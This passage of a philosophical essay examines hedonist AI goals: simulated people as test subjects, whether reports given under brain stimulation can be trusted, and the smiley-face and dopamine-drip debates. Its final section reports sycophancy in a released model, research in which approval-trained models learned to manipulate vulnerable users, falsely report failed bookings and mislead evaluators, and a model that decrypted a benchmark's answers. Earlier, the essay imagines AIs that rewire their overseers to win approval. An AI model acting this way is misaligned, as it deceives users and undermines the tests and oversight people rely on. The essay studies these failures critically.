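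The imagined AI can't easily avoid this dispute. A crude simulation, like the diary model, probably feels nothing, but it is also the least reliable at predicting how a drug Anna has never taken would make her feel. For that, the AI needs an emulation with the same internal causes as her brain, which is the kind of computer model most likely to have feelings, if any can.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, which a company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. In their 2024 draft, the company deceives Emma to test her, and whenever she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory and adjusts her settings. Bradley and Saad think we owe a system moral consideration if there is more than a negligible chance that it has interests. The draft also mentions researchers who simulated the brain networks involved in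 Parkinson's disease and remarked in passing that there were no limitations on virtual interventions. Similarly, SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* says that a model of the mouse cortex will let scientists evaluate treatments "safely". Both claims are presumably right about today's models, which leave out so much, but a model good enough for the AI's purposes might itself be harmed by the tests.

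Suppose the AI tries 1,000 options on simulated Annas and runs each for forty years, or 14,600 days. Ten leave the simulated Anna in agony at −1,000 units a day. If the simulations feel, those ten runs produce 10 × 14,600 × 1,000 = 146 million units of suffering. The liking implant, which the AI then chooses, gains the real Anna 90 units a day, or about 1.3 million over forty years. Bostrom calls this kind of harm to simulated people "mind crime", because it takes place entirely inside the machine's calculations.

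A total hedonist also has to count the simulations that went well. If the other 990 average 10 units a day, they contain about 144.5 million units of happiness, which offsets nearly all the suffering. Critics of the theory will see this as another reason to reject it, since the ten Annas in agony get nothing from the happiness of the rest.

The machine could reduce the suffering by stopping a simulation as soon as its score fell below zero, though this might amount to killing someone. It would also discard any treatment that starts with a bad month, and it would have to rely on the score in unfamiliar states, where the decoder is least reliable.

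### Simulated people in the total

The happy simulations threaten Anna as well. To find out that the implant gives her 100 units a day, the AI has to create a simulated Anna who enjoys 100 units a day. If the simulation runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, she experiences forty years of happiness in about two weeks. Edgeworth's doubt about clock time matters here, because those two weeks contain about 1,460 units of happiness by the clock but 1.46 million by the time she experiences. A hedonist should probably use experienced time, since that is what a person enjoys. The AI would then produce far more happiness by keeping the simulation running than by operating on the real Anna.

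The machine could also copy the simulated people. Bradley and Saad note that emulations would be easy to copy and would take vastly more computing power to develop than to run. So a machine that started modelling people in order to help them might end up using their resources to run the models. This is harder to argue against than converting the world into hedonium. Smart could reject minimal minds because he preferred complex and intellectual pleasures, but a simulated Anna can have all of the real Anna's memories and could enjoy mathematics or Beethoven as much as she does.

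The programmers could tell the machine to count only biological people. It would have no reason to leave the simulations running in Anna's place, but also no reason to prevent their suffering during the search. They could instead tell it to count the simulations' suffering but not their happiness. That would protect everyone, and someone with Pearce's negative utilitarian views could defend it. A classical hedonist couldn't, because they believe a simulated pleasure is worth as much as any other pleasure of the same size.

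Functionalists should therefore conclude that simulated happiness is real happiness, and that the AI's search is an experiment on people who haven't agreed to it. They don't have to think every simulation has feelings, and they disagree about how much of the brain's organisation a model has to reproduce to have them. Functionalism doesn't solve the calibration problem either. It implies that a perfect emulation feels whatever Anna would feel, but we still wouldn't know how many units of happiness that is.

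People who think only biological brains can feel should conclude that the search itself is harmless, even if the simulations appear to suffer badly. They can still use an emulation to predict Anna's brain activity. But they have even more reason to fear simulations replacing people, since they think the simulations would feel no happiness.

Someone who is unsure can't ignore either risk. Even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that the simulations feel, the expected suffering in the ten bad ones is 1.46 million units, slightly more than the real Anna gains from the implant. The machine could lower that chance by using a cruder model, but that model would be less reliable about the unfamiliar states the machine is searching for. To learn about those states without an emulation, the machine would have to switch on the implant in a volunteer and ask how they feel.

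## Whether reports given after drugging can be trusted

Suppose the volunteer is Anna. The machine switches on her implant and asks how she feels, and she says she has never been happier. It asks again after a month and after a year, and both times she gives the same answer and thanks it. The machine's defender will think her reports can be trusted, since nobody is better placed than Anna to know how she feels.

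Critics reply that the implant has altered her judgement as well as what she is judging. If a restaurant drugged its reviewers before they wrote, we would learn little from a five-star review, even if the food was excellent. But a drug can make a report unreliable in several ways, and some should worry a hedonist much more than others.

### What the drug might have changed

The drug might change what Anna says without changing what she feels. Many people become agreeable after two glasses of wine. Similarly, Anna might call her day wonderful because that is easier than thinking about the question.

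An implant might change how a person uses the happiness scale. Before the implant, she might rate an ordinary day 7 out of 10. If the implant gives her a new idea of what a 10 is, she may rate the same kind of day a 3, even though it feels exactly as it did before.

The current might change what Anna values. She used to want to finish her novel and see her son grow up. If she now wants only the current, she can truthfully say that she has everything she wants.

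Or the drug might remove Anna's memory of her old life, or her interest in it. When she says "I have never been happier", she is comparing her life now with her old one, and she can't do that properly if she no longer remembers it.

| What the drug changes | Hedonist | Desire theorist | Objective list theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she says, but not what she feels | The report is worthless | The report is no guide to whether she has what she wants | The report is no guide to her pleasure, but other evidence can show whether she has friends and knows the truth |
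| How she uses the scale | Nobody can compare her ratings from before and after | A minor problem, since she can say which life she prefers without using numbers | Only her pleasure becomes harder to compare |
| What she values | No problem, if she feels as good as she says | The most serious fault, since the drug created the desires it satisfies | Bad for her if she gives up something good, whatever she now thinks of it |
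| Her memory of the alternative, or her interest in it | Undermines the comparison, but not her report of how she feels now | Her failure to ask for her old life back is poor evidence of what she would choose | A loss of knowledge, and perhaps of the people she has forgotten |

A hedonist can ignore a change in Anna's values only if the pleasantness of a feeling doesn't depend on what she thinks of it. Suppose a drug leaves Anna's dull headache unchanged but makes her regard it as desirable. Sidgwick defines pleasure as a feeling we recognise as desirable, so on his account the headache seems to have become a pleasure. A hedonist who finds that absurd can say that pleasantness belongs to the feeling itself. But then Anna's opinion is only evidence of how good the feeling is, and a drug that improves her opinion of everything makes that evidence less reliable.

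### Ratings that move when the feeling doesn't

People's use of a scale is easy to shift, even without drugs. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991) asked German adults how successful they had been in life and gave them eleven numbers to choose from. When the numbers ran from 0 to 10, 34 per cent of people chose one between 0 and 5. When they ran from −5 to 5, only 13 per cent chose one between −5 and 0, the same half of the scale. The second group had presumably not led more successful lives. They seem to have read the negative numbers as failure, while the first group seem to have read the low positive numbers as merely a lack of success.

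Ratings can also shift because people learn something. George Howard and colleagues (1979) evaluated a US Air Force course that was meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before it. In interviews, they explained that the course had shown them how dogmatic they had been at the start. Researchers who suspect a shift like this can ask people afterwards to rate their starting point again, and compare that with a rating of how they are now, made on the same day.

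Anna's machine could also change how she rates her past. She rated her life 7 before the implant and rates it 9 now, but when asked to rate her old life again, she gives it 3. The measured improvement is therefore either 2 points or 6, depending on whether the machine uses her original rating of her old life or her new one.

The second rating isn't necessarily more accurate than the first. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik (2022) studied surveys that asked more than 50,000 people in Britain, France and Germany about their past and present satisfaction with life. Happy people remembered their lives improving more than they had, while unhappy people exaggerated how much theirs had got worse. Satisfaction with life is not the same as feeling good, but if ordinary contentment leads people to underrate their past, a drug that makes Anna ecstatic might do the same, and her 3 would then be an effect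 of the drug rather than a correction.

### Patients who asked for more current

A few people have already been in something like Anna's position. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery under the skin. Doctors can then adjust the current or turn it off. In Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, the science writer Lone Frank describes a 33-year-old German man who had electrodes in his reward system to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When the man needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate how he felt from 1 to 10.

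At 1 volt, the man rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts, the ratings were 3 and 6. At 4 volts, his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared, and he said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts, he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on 3 volts, which left him feeling roughly normal.

The next day, the patient asked Synofzik to turn up the voltage because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He and his colleagues later argued that patients shouldn't set the voltage themselves, just as they don't calibrate their own pacemakers. Frank replies that everyone is an expert on their own mood, whereas few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat.

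This man's request is better evidence than Anna's thanks. He made it at a setting where he felt roughly normal, after trying the higher ones, and he asked for a little more current, not the maximum. Euphoria is therefore unlikely to have taken over his judgement. But he had tried 4 volts only during a single appointment, so he couldn't know how several weeks at that setting would affect his life. A rating of 10 is also the highest the scale allows, so he could not have rated another setting higher even if it had felt twice as good.

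Nautilus also recounts a much more extreme case from 1986. An American woman had an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain and could adjust the current herself. She found that the stimulation felt erotic at close to full power. Over the next two years, she lost interest in her husband and children, often neglected to wash, and repeatedly gave herself an irregular heartbeat. She developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current, and her family eventually pressed her to get help.

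During those two years, she might well have told a doctor that she wanted to keep the device. But she had stopped paying attention to the rest of her life, so her answer would have been poor evidence that the device was better than what she had given up. Her constant use of the device doesn't show that she enjoyed the current either, since she could have wanted it without liking it. If she did enjoy it, a hedonist has to count that enjoyment, and can object only to the harm the device did to her health and family.

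Patients may also say what they think their doctors hope to hear, but one of the first people to receive deep brain stimulation for depression probably didn't. In 2003, the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano asked her to mention anything she noticed during the operation. Nothing happened when they sent 9 volts through the lowest contact on the electrode. When they reached 6 volts on the next contact, she asked whether they were doing something to her. She felt a great calm, like seeing the first green shoots after a long winter, and it vanished when they switched off the current.

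The machine could test Anna in the same way, by turning her implant on and off at random without telling her. If her reports change with the current, she isn't simply trying to please the machine. But this wouldn't rule out the possibility that the current makes her talk cheerfully without making her feel better, because her reports would change with the current in that case too. To detect that, the machine would need a sign of pleasure that doesn't depend on what she says, and researchers usually check such signs against what people say.

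### When the judge has new values

A change in values is harder to detect, since Anna may not be mistaken about anything. Philosophers call preferences "adaptive" when people have adjusted them to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's example, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

People may adapt their view of their own health in this way. Amartya Sen (1985) cites a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 per cent of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows were generally more deprived. Perhaps the widows had a lower standard of good health, or had come to think their health wasn't worth complaining about. Either way, it would be a mistake to conclude that they needed a doctor less than the widowers did.

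The widows had adapted to having too little, but the machine would deliberately make Anna content with something it could easily supply. It would then cite her contentment as evidence that it had been right to do so.

Still, the altered person isn't always the worse judge. *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing* (Heldmann, Berding and colleagues, 2012) describes a 38-year-old man receiving stimulation for severe alcohol addiction. He took fewer risks in a gambling task when the current was on than when it was off. His family might therefore prefer him to make decisions about his savings with the current on, though this is only one man and one game.

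### Bob, Diana and three ways of scoring

If the two Annas disagree about the implant, the machine needs a rule for deciding which of them to believe. Bob's case is simpler. An AI can turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and the original Bob rates each exposure at −100, while the altered Bob rates it at 100. Carroll and colleagues give the remaining payoffs in an appendix, for a case with the same mathematical structure. The original self rates being left alone at 10, and the altered self rates it at −100.

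Suppose the AI acts three times. It can influence Bob each time or leave him alone each time.

| Whose ratings count | Influence him three times | Leave him alone three times | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Influence |
| The original Bob throughout | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Leave alone |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Influence |

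In each row, mixing the two actions never does better than choosing the better one. In the bottom row, if the AI leaves Bob alone, he is still his original self at the end and rates that outcome 30. The altered Bob would rate the same outcome −300. Anna's gratitude a year after the operation is like the altered Bob's 300, and her horror at the thought of having missed it is like his −300.

If the AI uses Bob's ratings at each moment, it converts him only when it looks at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which the person can't change back. An AI that looks far enough ahead will always change the person if the altered self can keep giving higher ratings, on average, than the original self ever could.

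If the AI uses the ratings Bob gives at the end, it converts him even for the sake of a single step, because he approves by the time it asks him.

Using the original self's ratings protects Bob, but relying on any fixed desires can keep someone in a bad state if they start out in one. If a man endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot, and the chatbot serves those initial preferences, it will encourage those patterns.

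In the appendix's example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she hates while she is tired. Once she has exercised, she wants the AI to nudge her in future, even at times when she will hate it. The payoffs are the same as in the case of Bob and the opera, yet many people would side with the energised Diana and the original Bob. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether either change is welcome. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may be entitled to her evening on the couch. The machine's defender thinks Anna is like Diana, and the critics think she is like Bob, but neither side can prove it from how strongly she approves.

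A shift in how Bob uses the rating scale can reverse the verdict even for a hedonist who doesn't care about changes in values. Such a hedonist might say that Bob's ratings measure the wrong thing. If they measured how good each moment felt, a total of 100 would be better than 30, and Bob would be better off as a contented conspiracy theorist. This position is consistent, but it assumes that both Bobs use the same units. If the altered Bob's 100 is worth only 60 on the original Bob's scale, influencing him scores −100 + 60 + 60 = 20, which is less than 30, so the AI should leave him alone.

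The two Bobs could also exaggerate their reports to get the outcome they want. If the original Bob reports −171 instead of −100, influencing him scores −171 + 100 + 100 = 29, just low enough to stop the AI from doing so. The altered Bob can reverse this by reporting 101 each time, which raises the total to 31. The original Bob can then report an even lower number, and as Carroll and colleagues point out, this contest has no natural end.

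Kanwal and Tran also treat preferences as something an AI can change, but they make it harder to say what Anna prefers at any one time. They distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that form part of a person's identity, and general values, and argue that these can conflict at the same moment. The implant might change Anna's momentary wants but not her values, so that she keeps asking for the current while wishing she didn't.

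They also argue that asking people what they prefer can change the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, even if the probabilities are identical. The machine could ask Anna either whether she wants to keep feeling this good or whether she wants to get back to her novel and her son. She might answer yes to either question, even though both are about the same switch.

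### Why we believe patients who recover

Hardly anybody distrusts people who say that treatment has cured their depression, but we would have to if a drug made every later report worthless. *Ethical issues relating to deep brain stimulation for psychiatric disorders* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) argues that the ethical issues with implanted electrodes are no different from those that can arise with drugs or psychotherapy. The critics therefore need to say how Anna differs from a patient who has recovered.

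One difference is that we usually have other evidence about the patient. She can remember and describe her illness, she goes back to things she cared about before it, and her family notices the change. She can also still be unhappy. Mayberg says she takes her patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. Someone at 0 still has bad days and complains about side effects, so her saying the treatment was worth it is some evidence that it was. If Anna approves of everything that happens to her, her approval of the implant is not much evidence that it was worth having.

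A hedonist can object that returning to work and noticing one's family are signs of functioning well, which isn't the same as feeling good. Schermer's *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* discusses a woman who felt very happy with deep brain stimulation even though it hadn't reduced the symptoms of her obsessive-compulsive disorder. If her report was accurate, a hedonist should count the treatment as a success, and a doctor would have been wrong to dismiss the report because it didn't match her symptoms. Similarly, Anna's constant praise may be accurate because she really does feel wonderful all the time. But then we can't check it by seeing whether her reports get worse when her experiences do.

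### The judge who knows both sides

The machine's defender can also question Anna's earlier refusal of the implant. She had never felt its effects, so her horror was partly a guess. Mill addressed a similar dispute about higher and lower pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer. He thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only his own side of the question.

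On experience alone, this test seems to favour the implant, because the original Anna knows only ordinary life, while the Anna with the implant has experienced both. But Mill also wanted judges who had remained "equally susceptible to both classes of pleasures". He thought that people who sink into idleness and selfishness as they grow older have usually lost their capacity for the higher pleasures before they choose the lower ones. If the current is so strong that Anna can no longer enjoy her son's company, she doesn't meet this condition, even if she remembers enjoying it.

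The condition is reasonable, but someone could abuse it to disqualify anyone who chooses the implant. If choosing it counts as proof that Anna has lost her capacity for other pleasures, no testimony could support the implant. So Mill's followers need a separate test of that capacity, such as whether she still enjoys an afternoon with her son when the current is off.

People who have experienced two conditions can also disagree about how good one of them is. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) asked about life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. People who had one at the time rated life with it more highly than people whose colostomies had been reversed. Everyone in both groups had lived with and without a colostomy, so lack of experience doesn't explain the difference. The former patients might have forgotten how well they had coped, or the current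 patients might have lowered their standards. This suggests that experiencing both conditions isn't enough to make someone's judgement reliable, because the judgement also depends on which condition they are in when asked.

### Switching it off and asking again

The obvious remedy is to make the effects temporary and ask Anna about them afterwards. She agrees to try the implant for a week and first writes down what she cares about most. The machine collects her ratings during the week, switches off the current and waits for any after-effects to pass. It then asks her to compare that week with an ordinary one and say whether she wants the implant permanently.

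Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, recommend something similar for patients who already have electrodes. Stimulation can affect whether a patient is capable of making a decision and which treatment she chooses. They argue that doctors should use its reversibility to find out what the patient more authentically prefers.

Doctors have asked at least one patient to decide about a mind-altering treatment while it was switched off. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), an article in a Dutch medical journal, describes a 62-year-old man who became manic three years after he received brain electrodes for advanced Parkinson's disease. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. When his doctors adjusted the current, his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed. No setting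 gave him both a clear mind and reasonable movement, so the doctors asked him to choose with the current off, when they considered him competent. He chose to be manic and able to move, and the doctors had him committed to a psychiatric ward in line with his wishes.

This man had experienced both states and chose the altered one, whereas critics of the implant tend to assume that the unaltered person would refuse it. But his choice doesn't show that the mania felt good, since he may have accepted it only to be able to move. Switching off the current left him bedridden, so he wasn't in a neutral position either. Depressed patients might have a similar problem, since without the current they may be too hopeless to want any treatment. The remedy suits Anna better, because she is healthy and returns to an ordinary life when the current stops.

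If the drug only made Anna say cheerful things, asking her afterwards should reveal it. A shift in how she uses the scale also matters less, since she compares the two weeks on the same day. But she now has to rely on memory. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (1993) asked 32 men to hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. The longer trial involved more pain, but 69 per cent chose to repeat it, apparently because it ended less painfully. A machine could likewise improve Anna's memory of the week by turning the current down gradually at the end.

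A hedonist should therefore want the ratings Anna gave during the week as well as her judgement afterwards. If the two conflict, and there is no sign that the drug distorted the ratings, the hedonist has reason to believe the ratings, because they were made closer in time to the feeling. A desire theorist will give more weight to what she says afterwards, when she is again judging by the values she started with.

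The week might also spoil ordinary life by comparison. Philip Brickman and colleagues (1978) asked 22 lottery winners and 22 people who had not won how much they enjoyed everyday pleasures, such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners averaged 3.33 and the others 3.82. Perhaps the winners enjoyed breakfast less than they used to, or perhaps winning had changed what they meant by a 5. If Anna finds her novel dull after a week of bliss, she might choose the implant to escape a dullness that the implant caused. The machine should wait to see whether the dullness passes before it accepts her answer.

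Waiting until the drug has left Anna's blood may not be enough, because it could change her values permanently. Addiction, for example, can last long after the drug is gone. Her written list of what she cared about would help to show whether her values had changed, but not whether the change came from the drug or from something she had learned.

Drugs that distort people's reports become a serious problem when the machine tests many drugs and keeps the ones that people recommend. Suppose it tests 1,000, of which 20 would really make Anna's life better, and after the trials she recommends 15 of those. Of the other 980, 3 per cent leave her with a lasting attachment to the drug, so she recommends those 29 as well. Two-thirds of her 44 recommendations are then wrong, even though she rejected 97 per cent of the drugs that wouldn't help. If the machine chooses the drug she praises most, it may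 choose a bad one, because her praise may reflect how much the drug has changed her rather than how much it would improve her life.

The remedy also works only for changes the machine can undo. If the machine permanently rewires Anna's brain, she can never judge the result from her old point of view. Trying the rewiring on a simulated Anna and then restoring her from a saved copy would not help her judge it, because the restored Anna would remember nothing of the experience.

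## Whether a highly intelligent AI would carry out the plan

The discussion so far assumes that the machine carries out whichever treatment scores highest. Some computer scientists think that a machine intelligent enough to rebuild Anna's brain would realise that nobody who asks for happiness means this, and so wouldn't do it. Others think it would realise this and do it anyway. The argument began with a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

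### Machines that love us

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected controlling machines with laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He argued that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He wanted to give machines the right emotions instead. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what they had learned into more intelligent machines as basic values, so that human happiness rewarded those machines and unhappiness punished them.

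Hibbard saw that a machine could do harm if it judged everyone's happiness by a single number. If four people are at 10 and a fifth is at −10, their average happiness is 6, and a machine can raise it to 10 by killing the fifth. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), he suggested that machines should keep counting dead people at the lowest possible level of happiness. If that level is −100, killing the fifth person lowers the average to −12.

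In a book chapter that he circulated in 2006 and published in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the 2001 proposal as an example of failure. He asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling faces would also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligence that took its values from that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

In the email exchange *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than we do, so a smiley would hardly fool it. He also said he had changed his design so that the machine would keep relearning what happiness looks like, and the people it recognised as human would reward it for agreeing with them. His main complaint, put most sharply in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), was that Yudkowsky's AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell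 a smiley from a human face.

### Telling things apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the AI is the code, so it can't look the code over from outside and return it if it seems wrong. While the AI is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so its trainers never get the chance to correct it for making them. By the time it can, the trainers' frowns count for very little beside trillions of tiny smiles.

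In his next email, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley from a face. The problem is that it might still put both in the same category. Suppose its training data contains pictures of three smiling people, marked as good, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad. The rules "smiling people are good" and "anything smile-shaped is good" both fit this data perfectly. Once superintelligent, the AI sees eighteen new pictures, including two of smiling people and three of smileys. The first rule marks only the two people as good, while the second also marks the three smileys. Neither the new pictures nor more computing power would show which rule its makers intended. Anna's decoder had the same weakness, because two formulas for her pleasure gave the same results for every ordinary day but very different results for bliss.

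In his last reply (2006), Hibbard argued that people agree almost unanimously about what a human being is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify things as they do. This improves on the 2001 design, because people can correct the machine when it meets something new. But Yudkowsky had already pointed out that the machine must also recognise agreement, and tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement. A less exotic problem is that if the machine first wires everybody's brains to make them feel happy, the people it consults may sincerely agree that they are happy.

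Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, raised the case closest to Anna's. He said that Hibbard's machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that it would aim at long-term satisfaction with life rather than immediate pleasure, and Powell suggested that it would then switch on the "satisfaction centres". Hibbard (2006) answered that we don't recognise people whose pleasure centres are permanently on as satisfied with their lives. He said that we look for love, meaningful work, an active life and curious conversation, and that the machine would too.

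Hibbard's answer may protect Anna, but it gives up hedonism. His machine assigns value to lives that most people would call satisfied, whereas a hedonist who thinks the electrode feels wonderful has no reason to care whether Anna's neighbours would call hers a good life.

### The dopamine drip

The psychologist Gary Marcus brought the worry to a wider public in *Moral Machines*, a 2012 post on the New Yorker's website. He wrote that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might "consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". A literal drip would not work, because very little dopamine gets from the blood into the brain. Hospitals give it intravenously to raise blood pressure. A superintelligence would know this, so the drip is best read as standing for whatever treatment would raise measured happiness.

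Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, set out to show that the whole scenario is incoherent. He concentrates on a version by Luke Muehlhauser, in which a machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. If a person seriously proposed this as the way to universal happiness, most of us would doubt their sanity, and Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent for proposing the same thing. His argument goes roughly like this:

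1. An AI that nobody can stop must know a great deal, including facts about itself.
2. It therefore knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concept of happiness may not match the real thing, its probabilities may contain errors, and it has to cut its calculations short.
3. When it announces the drip, its makers protest that they never meant this.
4. Their protest is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
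5. A machine that takes evidence seriously would therefore stop and reconsider.

To carry out the plan, the machine would have to treat its own conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and says it contradicts what the machine knows about itself. He argues only that a highly intelligent AI couldn't tolerate such a contradiction, not that it would share our values.

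Step 4 is right if the machine is trying to work out what its makers want. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that they want the drip. If they do, there is one chance in a thousand that they will protest like this, and if they don't, they almost certainly will. Once they protest, its confidence should fall to

(0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. A machine that still proceeded on the assumption that they wanted the drip would be a very poor reasoner.

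The main reply to Loosemore is that the makers' protests may not bear on what the AI needs to know. If its goal is to raise a dopamine score, it needs to know whether the drip raises that score. The makers would protest just as loudly either way, so their protests give it no reason to change its belief about that. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online response, makes this argument on Yudkowsky's behalf. It calls the doctrine "completely crazy" and denies that Yudkowsky holds it. On his view, the AI listens to the protests, updates its beliefs and still gives people the drip.

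Many people who know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children use contraception without feeling that they have made a mistake. Knowing why the desire evolved doesn't make them want children. An AI could likewise understand its makers' purpose perfectly and have a different one.

Loosemore discusses a possible safeguard, "checking code" that compares the AI's motives with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this a good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire the programmers. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check before it acts would rewire people before checking. That is a fair question if the rule is "do nothing until they approve". It doesn't help if the goal is "get as much approval as possible", because rewiring the programmers is one way to achieve that goal, and the Golem Genie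 obeys only the exact wording of its instructions.

### What each side has to assume

Much of the dispute is about the AI's design. Loosemore thinks his opponents have in mind a logical AI with explicit goals and a number to maximise. He prefers a design in which a huge number of weak constraints jointly produce each decision, as he thinks they do in human brains, so that no single badly worded goal can determine what the AI does. He adds that nobody has built a logical AI with human-level general intelligence, whereas about seven billion human minds of the kind he prefers already existed when he wrote.

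Human minds are mixed evidence that such a design would be safe, though. Many intelligent people have done terrible things without an explicit number to maximise, even as their victims protested. Loosemore's design might remove the danger of one bad formula but still produce a machine with bad values spread throughout it.

Loosemore also claimed that a logical AI would notice the contradiction in its design and turn itself into the safer kind. A longer version of his argument, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, says only that the modified AI would "probably" be safer. That caution is sensible, because an AI that wants a high dopamine score has a reason to repair faults that lower the score but need not see wanting the score as a fault.

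So Loosemore needs the machine's goal to depend on what it learns about people's intentions, and Hibbard needs its measure to stay open to correction by people it hasn't altered. Yudkowsky needs a goal that the makers fix imperfectly at the start, and that the machine keeps as it grows more powerful. The same protest has different effects on differently built machines:

| The machine's goal | What the protest tells it | What it does |
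|---|---|---|
| A high dopamine score | People may try to stop it | Goes ahead, and allows for resistance |
| Whatever its makers meant | It has probably misunderstood them | Stops and asks |
| The greatest total pleasure | People dread the treatment | Subtracts the dread, and goes ahead if the total is still higher |

Loosemore's argument works well if the machine's goal is to do whatever its makers meant. But if the makers were strict hedonists who meant the greatest total of pleasure, the plan doesn't depend on any misunderstanding. They won't protest, and other people's protests are no evidence that the machine has misread its instructions.

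One might still hope that a superintelligence would discover the correct morality and adopt it, whatever its makers had intended. This requires that there are moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find them, and that finding them would change what it wants. Tännsjö thinks hedonistic utilitarianism is true. If he is right and these three conditions hold, even a machine built to protect Anna's freedom would eventually favour using the electrode.

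### Systems trained to please

The AI systems that people use today are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) retells the smiley-face dispute and sides with Hibbard and Loosemore. He argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and need both to judge what is relevant to a question. He therefore rejects Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" for these systems. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

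Heylighen is right that a language model starts out with some understanding of what people mean. If asked whether the dopamine drip would satisfy a request for happiness, it will explain why not. Yudkowsky's 2006 picture of a network that has only a few labelled smiles to learn from looks dated by comparison. But a model trained on text about kindness has also been trained on text about flattery and fraud, and further training affects which of these appear in its behaviour. Heylighen accepts that systems exploit badly specified rewards, and thinks the real task is getting models to apply the ethical values they have learned.

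The problem appeared publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

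Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to win approval from simulated users, in roles such as therapist and booking assistant. Some models learned to encourage harmful habits such as drug use, or to claim that a failed booking had gone through. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. A tester who talked to a few ordinary users would probably not have noticed the manipulation.

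Those users were simulated, but Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) used real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on approval, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. The training made people approve of more answers without making the models any better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but convincing wrong answers earned approval, so training produced more of them.

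Models also pursue scores in ways that defeat the purpose of the test. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions meant to measure how well an AI can find obscure facts on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that on two of these questions, its model Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, then found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Anthropic did not regard this as a failure of the model's values, since nobody had told it to restrict its search. That is reasonable, and the case is mild, but a model that could work out that it was taking a test could presumably also see that decrypting the answers would defeat the test's purpose.

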